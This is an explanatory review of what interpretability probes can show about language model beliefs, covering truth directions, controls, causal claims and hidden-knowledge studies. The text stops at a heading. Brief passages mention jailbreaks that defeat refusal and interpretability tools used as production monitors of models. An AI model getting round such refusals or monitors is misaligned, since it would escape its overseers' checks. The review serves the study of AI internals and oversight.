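# What Interpretability Probes Can and Cannot Establish About Language Model Beliefs and Training Data

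## What a probe is and the three claims made from it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The property might be whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is true. Probing is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a neural network's internal workings as well as its outputs. The numbers are hard to interpret because they result from automatic training and nobody labels them. If a probe predicts a property well on new examples, the numbers contain information about that property.

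According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), perhaps the first probing studies appeared in 2015, when researchers predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from word vectors. Later studies probed for truth, deception and attitudes to groups of people, and drew broader conclusions. Researchers now cite probes as evidence that a model believes something, that its training data caused that belief, and that it favours some groups over others. How well a probe supports these claims depends on what it measures.

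### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes its steps. First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the paper's example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each identifier with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training.

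The model's layers update these vectors one after another. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second step then transforms each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector might start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention may remove the animal features. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

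The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. We can picture each activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and training a probe means finding a direction in that space.

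The model's own parameters come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast body of text. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the training procedure compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage that shapes behaviour, for instance by training the model to follow instructions or give answers that human raters prefer. A trait of the finished model can come from either stage, which complicates any claim that "the training data" produced it.

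### Training a linear probe

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true). They run each statement through the model, save one activation from each, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activation. This process doesn't change the model.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The logistic version turns that score into a probability:

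p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The weights define a direction in activation space, and statements whose activations lie further along it score higher. Researchers call this a truth direction when it separates true statements from false ones.

A simpler recipe skips the optimisation. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

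w = mean(h for true) − mean(h for false)

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses this difference of means to separate a model's successful attempts at problems from its failed ones.

The two recipes can disagree, and a toy case shows how. Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries, and six statements:

| Statement | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score, before adding *b* |
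|---|---|---|---|
| True 1 | (3, 0) | 9 | 3 |
| True 2 | (5, 2) | 15 | 3 |
| True 3 | (7, 4) | 21 | 3 |
| False 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| False 2 | (2, 2) | 6 | 0 |
| False 3 | (4, 4) | 12 | 0 |

The true statements average (5, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so the difference of means is (3, 0). A probe using this direction ignores the second entry and ranks False 3 above True 1. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which gives every true statement a score of 3 and every false one a score of 0. With *b* = −1.5, the probabilities are σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 for the true statements and σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18 for the false ones. Further training would scale up the weights and push these probabilities towards 1 and 0.

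Logistic regression does better in this example, but its direction can mix truth with an unrelated property. If truth adds 3 to the first entry and sentence length adds equal amounts to both, then (3, 0) is exactly what truth contributes, and (1, −1) combines truth with a correction for length. Marks and Tegmark (2023) make this argument for the difference of means in *The Geometry of Truth*. In real models, they found that the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression, and that altering activations along its directions had more effect on the model's output.

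*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared both recipes with a third and chose logistic regression because it carried over best between kinds of truth. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two recipes on medical questions and found small gaps between them for all but one style of wording. For that style, the difference of means did better in all four models, by an average of 0.07 on the 0-to-1 AUROC scale explained below. The choice of recipe therefore often makes little difference to accuracy, but it matters more when someone wants to say what the direction is.

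### Choices that shape the score

Researchers must also pick a layer to probe. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer and found that simple factual statements became separable in the early to middle layers, while arithmetic statements became separable only much later. Researchers who probe a single layer can easily assume that their result holds for the whole model.

The choice of token matters too. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can carry information from the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the closing full stop. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false. Ying and colleagues averaged the activations over tokens.

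Labels deserve more suspicion than they usually get because they come from the researchers' answer key. A truth probe therefore learns to predict what is true, which differs from what the model represents as true when the model has a fact wrong. Marks and Tegmark reduce this problem by using statements their models very likely understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four."

A probe should be judged only on held-out examples, which it never saw in training, because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always fit its training labels, even random ones. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, while a probe on a model of this size has thousands of weights. The data must also be split carefully. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* keeps all attempts at the same problem in the same group, so that a probe cannot score higher by having seen the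 problem in training. But it then reports the best score across layers without a further held-out set, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

The usual score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The toy example has nine true–false pairs. The difference of means orders eight of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89, and logistic regression orders all nine, for an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe separates the classes but has them backwards. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a probe can score 1 and still classify every statement as true if its constant *b* is badly off.

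### The three claims

Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 when classifying held-out statements as true or false from a model's activations. The modest conclusion is that truth is decodable from those activations, meaning that the probe predicts it better than a stated baseline. People usually want to make further claims, which are of three kinds.

- **The model believes P.** This concerns the model's present state, and the part some internal signal plays in what the model does.
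- **The training data caused this representation.** This concerns the model's history. A probe reads only the finished model and never touches the documents that went into it.
- **The model judges group A above group B.** This concerns evaluation. It needs the probe's score to mean something like approval, which is a lot to ask of a score that could also track how familiar a name is.

All three claims can come from one study. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the first in their title, *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, and reported that the model Mistral "implicitly prefers" Europe to Africa even though it declines to answer when asked. They also suggested that the pro-Western pattern comes from training text that is mostly English, but their probe cannot test this.

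### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose matching claims like these to evidence using the causal ladder, computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. By their rule, evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request.

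**Association** means that activations correlate with refusal. To test for it, researchers gather prompts, note which ones the model refuses, and check whether the activations predict refusal. In symbols, they test whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), where *y* is refusal and *h* is the activation. A positive result supports the statement "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal". An earlier layer might detect something else, such as alarming vocabulary, that affects both this layer's activations and the decision to refuse. A probe would succeed in that case too, so even a high score from ordinary probing shows only association.

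In an **intervention**, researchers overwrite the activation *h* with a chosen value, let the rest of the computation run, and compare refusal rates. In Pearl's notation, this is p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the experimenter set the value instead of letting the model compute it. If refusals rise or fall, the researchers can say that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may produce the same effect. They also can't assume the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into complying).

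**Counterfactual** questions concern a single case. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? The answer supports a claim about that run only. Joshi and colleagues hold that most interpretability experiments don't support counterfactual claims. Such claims require a structural model, which is an explicit account of how the variables depend on one another and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

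That last point is debatable. A network that runs without random sampling gives the same output for the same input, so a researcher can replay the jailbreak with one activation changed and see what would have happened. For claims about raw activations, the network arguably serves as its own structural model. The objection of Joshi and colleagues is stronger when the claim is about a concept. To support the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must know which change to thousands of numbers amounts to recognising harm and nothing else.

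The ladder also applies to training data, where intervening means changing the data. Finding that a model's activations match patterns in its training text shows an association. Researchers can intervene by training a second model without that text and comparing the two models.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. About one claim in eight was two rungs too high on the causal ladder, typically because it reported a probing result with the verb "encodes". These figures are uncertain. A language model made the main annotations, agreement among the seven models that classified the claims was only moderate, and the 53.5% falls to 47% when conventional phrases are treated more leniently. The coding scheme also puts "encodes" and "represents"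 on the counterfactual rung, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". The study is therefore better evidence of how the wording could mislead readers than of how often researchers are wrong.

### Decodable, represented, used, believed

Much of the trouble comes from four words that writers swap freely.

The claim that a property is *decodable* is the weakest of the three, and a probe with a proper baseline can establish it. This claim describes the activations and the probe together. A probe's failure proves less than its success, because a linear probe can miss a property that the model stores in a more complicated form, or at a different layer or token.

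Saying that information is *represented* is a stronger claim, though people disagree about how much stronger. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares the concept across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, argues that it may not be enough for the information to be in a format that some hypothetical decoder could easily use. If the information never reaches other parts of the system, it plays no role in behaviour or in any explanation of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a 2023 proposal by the philosopher Harding, which requires that the system use the information to perform a particular task. The paper objects that tying the definition to a task makes it less general. A writer who says that a model "represents" truth should say which standard applies.

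*Used* means that the information affects what the model does, and it takes an intervention to show that. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the model relies on the same information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into about 16,000 simpler features. They ranked these twice, once by how closely they align with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The tops of the two lists shared only about 12% of their features. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features that align best with the probe are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

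The claim that a model *believes* something is stronger than the claim that it uses a signal. Marks and Tegmark report that LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country to follow the words "The city of Paris is not in". The model presumably uses some link between Paris and France to make that prediction, but it would be odd to conclude that it believes Paris is not in France. A signal has to meet further criteria to count as a belief, and philosophers dispute what those criteria are.

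## Controls that show whether a probe's success is about the model

Any claim about a model's beliefs starts from the more modest claim that a probe can decode information from the model, and the strength of that claim depends on the baseline. A probe can beat guessing, the easiest baseline, by memorising examples or by using wording that reveals the label. We learn little about the model in either case, so researchers have built tougher comparisons.

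### Why high accuracy can be cheap

Suppose researchers have 300 labelled sentences and a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation. A linear probe then has 4,097 adjustable values: one weight per entry, plus the constant *b*. Write each label as *y* = 1 or *y* = −1. To fit the training data perfectly, the probe needs to satisfy

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 300

A linear probe with 4,097 parameters has to satisfy only 300 equations when it is trained on 300 labeled sentences. Unless some sentences' activations are exact weighted combinations of others, it can fit any labels perfectly, even ones assigned by coin flip. With 8,194 sentences, it still has an even chance of fitting coin-flip labels perfectly, by a theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965.

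Held-out sentences expose this kind of fit, because a probe trained on coin flips should get about half of them right. With a small test set, though, a probe can score well above half by chance. If the researchers hold out 60 of their 300 sentences, a worthless probe has roughly an 8% chance of getting 36 or more right, which is 60% accuracy. If they try 12 layers and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 62%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but a best-of-12 score of 60% is still weak evidence.

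A linear probe can read out properties that a network never learned, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) describe in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A network with random weights turns its input into many arbitrary curved functions of that input. Given enough of them, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function. A large test set doesn't solve this problem, because the probe has found a real relationship between the input and the label and so also succeeds on new data.

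Their simulation starts from two hidden coordinates, chosen at random from a square. A fixed set of 256 random waves scrambles the coordinates, and a small neural network processes the result. One version of the network keeps its random initial weights, and another is trained to make the coordinates easy to read. The researchers probe both versions for the coordinates and score each probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that its predictions account for. Once the random network has about 100 hidden units, its R² is close to 1, as good as the trained network's.

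Reverse predictivity, which means predicting the activations from the coordinates, separates the trained networks from the random ones. In a network with 1,024 units, the reverse R² was 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 after training without one. For random networks it levelled off near 0.2. The coordinates could be decoded from the random networks' activations, but they explained only about a fifth of the variance in them.

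Kutluozen and colleagues also tested six real models, but all were vision transformers, which process images. Their activations had more structure than a random network's, but fell well short of mostly tracking the probed properties. Applying the test to truth in language models would need some care, because an activation at the end of a sentence also carries topic, grammar and much else. Truth would therefore account for a small share of the activation's variation even in a model that tracks truth perfectly. The paper's partial remedy is to divide the reverse score by the highest score that the activations would allow any single property to reach.

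### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to keep the activations, shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Repeating this many times shows how well a probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained a probe to separate valid from invalid logical conclusions, and shuffled the labels within each type of argument. The probe's success is unlikely to be luck (p ≤ 0.001). Because they shuffled within types, it is also unlikely that the probe had only learned which types contain more valid conclusions.

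Shuffling the labels can't rule out a confound, because it breaks their link to everything else at once. If true sentences are longer than false ones, a probe that reads length will fail on shuffled labels and succeed on the real ones, just as a truth probe would.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control aimed at memorisation, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Probing studies at the time often predicted each word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random label and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might have label 7 wherever it appeared. The labels mean nothing, and a probe can predict them for new sentences only by having memorised which word goes with which. They defined selectivity as

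selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Two probes might both identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but one gets 90% on the control task, for a selectivity of 5 points, while the other gets 60%, for a selectivity of 35. The first probe could have reached its score largely by memorising words, so its 95% accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. The idea of selectivity led researchers towards simple probes, which have less capacity to memorise.

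Truth probes need a different version of this control, since most statements appear only once in a dataset. Researchers could give each city a random label, train a probe on some statements about those cities and test it on others. If this probe does nearly as well as a truth probe tested the same way, the truth probe might be recognising cities. Researchers can also avoid the problem by keeping every city in the test set out of the training set.

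### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. They did this to show that running many statistical tests without correcting for their number can produce false positives.

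*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a copy of BERT, a language model from Google. All its weights were random, so it had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations. Several directions in these activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out data.

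The correlations are mostly explained by the number of tests. Testing 600 combinations of layer and direction at p < 0.05 should produce about 30 passes by luck, and the paper says that a standard correction removes this example. It is more troubling when a probe beats chance by a wide margin but does little better than the same probe on a randomised network.

Such cases are possible because a random network still gives each token its own arbitrary vector. A review containing "awful" therefore produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews. The right comparison is between the trained network and an untrained copy of it. If probes on both score 0.80, training added nothing that the probe can detect. According to the paper, this test eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

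Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers to see where the information becomes readable, or compare the model with a partly trained copy to see when it does. The paper proposes these null models as part of a wider reporting procedure.

### Classifiers that see only the text

A random network is a roundabout way to find out what the wording gives away. Researchers can also train a classifier on the text itself, without using any model's activations. Garg (2026) does this in *How High Is 0.6?* for four well-known probing studies. Garg calls the text classifier's score the floor and the best achievable score the ceiling, and measures how far the probe climbs from one to the other:

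U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's text classifiers mostly used n-grams, which are short runs of characters or words. Here are the results for the three studies that Garg scored by accuracy:

| What the probe predicts | Floor without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth: trained on statements about cities and their negations, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |
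| A chatbot user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Contents of each Othello square: black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Contents of each Othello square: mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Truth probes do well on this measure. In the first row, U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94, so the probe covers 94% of the distance from floor to ceiling. But that result depends on testing the probe on a different kind of statement from the ones it was trained on. When Garg both trained and tested the text classifier on these number comparisons, it scored 0.97 to 0.99. Marks and Tegmark chose the statements to get trustworthy labels, but a classifier can predict those labels from the wording. For example, a statement that begins "Ninety-four is larger than" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn this without comparing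 any numbers.

The probes for user attributes fare much worse. Counting words predicts the attributes about as well as these probes, which are supposed to show that a chatbot forms a representation of the person it is talking to. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so the text was full of clues. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user. That seems right, because even if the model had one, a probe couldn't show it on this data.

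The Othello rows come from a model trained on lists of moves in the board game, where captured discs change colour. Garg set the floor using a summary of who placed each disc, ignoring all later captures. The probe for black and white did worse than this summary, but the probe for "mine" and "theirs" (the player to move and the opponent) did far better. This is good evidence that the model tracks captures in those terms.

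The floor set by a text classifier depends on how good the classifier is. Activations can't contain more information about a label than the text that produced them, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier would match any probe. A large language model reading the statement would make an excellent truth classifier, but its success wouldn't show that the probed model has no representation of truth. Beating an n-gram classifier shows that the model did some processing beyond registering the wording, but not how much, or whether that processing was a judgement of truth.

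Labels about the model's own performance are different because the difficulty of the question predicts them well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used questions in three categories, which the models answered correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time, so the category alone is a good predictor of correctness. A probe on the activations was 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall than the best baseline built from the prompt, and 2.5 points less accurate within the category of obscure questions, but both differences are within the noise. As the paper points out, whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, so the activations need not contain that information.

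### The model's own confidence

A language model's output already reveals some of its internal information through the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. If a probe only recovers those probabilities, researchers could have read them directly from the output.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured the overlap for probes that predict a model's loss on each token, which is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the probe's rank correlation with loss fell from 0.51 to 0.29 after Carmichael controlled for the model's confidence in its top choice and the overall size of the activation. Controlling for both removed an average of 60% of the correlation across 14 models. Probes with random weights and probes trained on shuffled labels both scored near zero, so the earlier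 controls would not have revealed the overlap.

Loss is a function of the output probabilities, so naturally confidence explains much of it. The share could be quite different for a truth probe. The part that confidence doesn't explain can still be useful. On question answering, Carmichael's probe caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output-confidence monitoring missed, while flagging 20% of cases.

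Villuri and colleagues found a vivid case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. They gave it a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and prompted it to answer YES or NO according to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. They then scored several ways of separating valid conclusions from invalid ones:

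| What the researchers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.50 |
| A separate text encoder | 0.64 |
| Word overlap | 0.76 |
| The model's preference for YES over NO | 0.89 |
| A probe on the model's activations | 0.96 |
| A probe on the activations of another model, Phi-3.5 | 0.99 |

The fourth row uses the margin, which is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 6, 7 and 8, and three invalid ones have margins of 3, 4 and 5. The model answers YES to all six, but a cut-off of 5.5 would get every answer right. Something similar happened in Qwen3-0.6B, where moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's activations. Without the fourth row, it would look as if the model had worked out the answer and was hiding it.

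The probe still beat the margin, by 0.076 in this model and by 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. On a second task, tracking an ant's moves across a grid, the probe's lead was larger when the paths were short (0.70 against 0.59). So activations can contain information that is missing from the output, but comparing a probe only with the model's final answers exaggerates how much is missing.

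*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports gains of a similar size. In one task, the correct label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. Adding activations to an output-based error detector improved AUROC by 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model. The identifier's name alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left very little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, activations added 0.029 and 0.060.

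### Another model's activations

In the last row of that table, a probe on Phi-3.5, a model from a different company, separated the conclusions better than a probe on Qwen itself. This doesn't count against the claim that Qwen computes validity, because both models received the same premises and could have computed it from them. A cross-model comparison matters when the claim is about something private to one model, such as whether it is about to make a mistake.

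Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Masked by Consensus*. They used three models of similar size (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and five datasets, three of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they recorded which questions it answered correctly and trained a probe to predict these successes from its own activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer. For comparison, they trained other probes to predict the same successes from the activations of the other models, and of a separate text-embedding model, as these read the same question.

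On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage in predicting its successes. In mathematics, other models' activations predicted them just as well, and the same was true for two of the three models on factual questions. Gemma's own activations did predict its factual successes better, but they were usually also the best at predicting the other models' successes. This suggests that Gemma represents question difficulty better than the other models do, which isn't the same as having information about itself.

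Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison was misleading. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal in Llama's activations that predicts whether Llama will succeed will usually predict whether Qwen will too. The researchers therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

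On those questions, a model's own activations outperformed the other language models' activations in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was near zero in early layers and began to grow around layers 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts. In mathematics there was still no advantage, and on GSM1K other models' activations usually did better, though each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 of those problems.

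The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%, a figure that's easy to misread. It's the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

(own score − best other score) / (1 − best other score)

After the researchers added a larger Qwen model to the comparison, the advantage in plain AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. These figures imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, where 0.5 is guessing. At the best layer, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.08.

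The test is also slightly biased toward finding a gap. On a question where the two models disagree, any signal about the other model's success leads to the wrong prediction, so part of the gap may come from the other model's probe getting worse. That would still require some model-specific information, but in the other model. The result therefore supports the claim that models have private information about factual questions, but not much that these probes can read.

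It's also unclear whether this information is about correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. When a model gives a false answer based on a familiar association, its internal processing closely resembles that behind a true answer. A probe could therefore predict many correct answers by detecting recall, but still miss errors where the model recalled the wrong thing.

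### Do models know more than they say?

These controls are directly relevant to the popular claim that language models have knowledge that never appears in their answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful case for this claim. It pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Knowledge is hidden if a method that uses the model's internal activations does better than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

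One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It's a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There are two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, and the same probability adjusted for length ranked two. The probability that Gemma would respond "True" when presented with each answer ranked five pairs correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight.

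The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In every setting, the probe ranked more pairs of answers correctly than the best output method did, by a relative average of 40%. (If the output method ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a 40% relative gap would put the probe at 70%.) The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, and 12.5% in a smaller experiment with the larger Qwen3-32B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

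The study already deals with several of the problems above. No person, company or work in the test questions appeared in the probe's training questions, so the probe couldn't have memorised the answers. A badly placed cut-off like the one Villuri and colleagues found can't explain the gap either, because the measure depends only on how each method ranks the answers. Villuri and colleagues say that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their evidence comes mainly from tasks where the model judges logical conclusions and the prompt contains everything it needs. The result could well be different for obscure facts that a model must recall.

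A more serious worry is that three output methods may not be enough, because the definition counts knowledge as hidden only if the probe beats every possible output method. Gekhman and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound because a better probe might find more, but the 40% could also be too high, since a better output method would shrink the gap.

A paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), first titled *Correctness Is a Direction*, shows how much this can matter. In the first version, they computed a difference-of-means direction from correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions and used it to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, from 44% to 67% on a set of school science questions. They concluded that the model's internal representation contains more information about correctness than its output uses.

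A new output baseline changed the conclusion of the paper, which is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The first version scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its wording, without showing the model the alternatives, which penalises correct answers with unusual phrasing. The new baseline labels the options with letters, shows them together and compares the probabilities of the letters. The direction still beats the old baseline in 34 of 36 comparisons, but it loses to the best lettered baseline in all 36. TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, remains an exception.

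None of the three output methods in Gekhman and colleagues' study shows the model its candidate answers side by side, so this stronger baseline might also narrow their gap. A text-only check would also help with the answers the model never generated, because the researchers added those by hand from a dataset whose phrasing might differ from the model's own in ways a probe can detect.

Two other papers report evidence of hidden knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes identified the correct option more often than the models chose it. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model, given activations and a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model did in its written answers, especially for less common statistics. Both papers compare a probe trained on the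 task with a model answering without such training, and the same kind of comparison misled researchers in the Qwen3-0.6B case. This concern applies less to the economics paper, because the linear model still did better on some statistics for which it had seen no labels.

Some models probably hold obscure facts that they rarely express, but how much they hold is much less certain. Researchers who claim that a model has hidden knowledge should name the output baseline that the probe beat.

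### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods replace a probe's fixed labels with descriptions in words. Researchers insert an activation from one model into a second language model, often a copy of the first, and prompt it to describe what the activation contains. This is appealing because a description could reveal something that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe predicts only the labels it was trained on.

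But the second model can also draw on what it learned in its own training. If the activation comes from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the description mentions Paris, the link to Paris might have been in the activation, or the second model might have supplied it after recognising the tower. The input-only control can be used here too, by giving the second model the original text instead of the activation and checking whether its answers get worse. Ashuach and colleagues summarise earlier findings that the descriptions often reflect what the describing model had already learned, and that these methods can succeed on benchmarks without any access to the activations. A fairer benchmark would use facts that the first model has learned and the second has not.

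Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that these tools were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that catches problems can be useful even if its descriptions draw partly on the second model's general knowledge, but that knowledge would confound a claim about what the first model believes.

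## What truth probes track when wording, task or conversation changes

A truth probe can pass the controls on its own dataset and still track something other than truth. If the true statements are also the ones that sound most familiar, or that the model recalls most easily, testing on similar statements won't show which property the probe uses. A transfer test trains the probe on one kind of material and tests it on another, chosen so that truth no longer coincides with familiarity or ease of recall.

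Suppose a probe's training set contains only affirmative statements about cities, like the first two rows below. Each of the three right-hand columns fits that training set perfectly.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country go together? | True and free of negation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | no |
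| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | no |

On negated statements, a probe that tracks truth has an AUROC of 1. A probe that tracks the link between city and country ranks every false statement above every true one, so its AUROC is 0. That score still reflects real information, though about geography. A probe that tracks the last column gives all negated statements the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that tracks likely text would behave much like one that tracks the middle column, because "France" may remain the most likely next word even when the statement contains "not".

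Testing a truth probe on negated statements can't rule out everything else the probe might track. Researchers also need falsehoods the model recalls easily, to check whether the probe tracks ease of recall, and conversations in which a false answer fits, to check whether it tracks the answer that fits the conversation.

When a probe fails on new material, it may have tracked the wrong property, but the model may instead represent truth differently there or be unable to judge the new statements at all. Checking the model's own answers would help test the last explanation, but not every study does this.

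### Early probes and negation

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from the activations of OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventions. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, and the probes generally did well. This looked like evidence of a truth signal that didn't depend on the subject matter.

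Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for another Meta model, LLaMA 30B, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The probes' accuracy ranged from 69% to 88% on the six unseen topics. The researchers then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated science facts, and to between 43% and 56% on negated statements about companies.

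Probes still did poorly on negated statements after training on more data. For the science test, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training set, such as "The earth orbits the sun" labelled true, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. The new probes got only 53% to 60% of the negated science facts right. The equivalent test on companies gave 57% to 63%.

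Besides negation, they raise the problem that a probe might track "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" instead of truth. These are hard to separate from truth with labelled data, because researchers need statements whose labels nobody would dispute, and those tend to be widely believed and easy to verify. A larger dataset collected in the same way would have the same problem.

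### Searching for truth without labels

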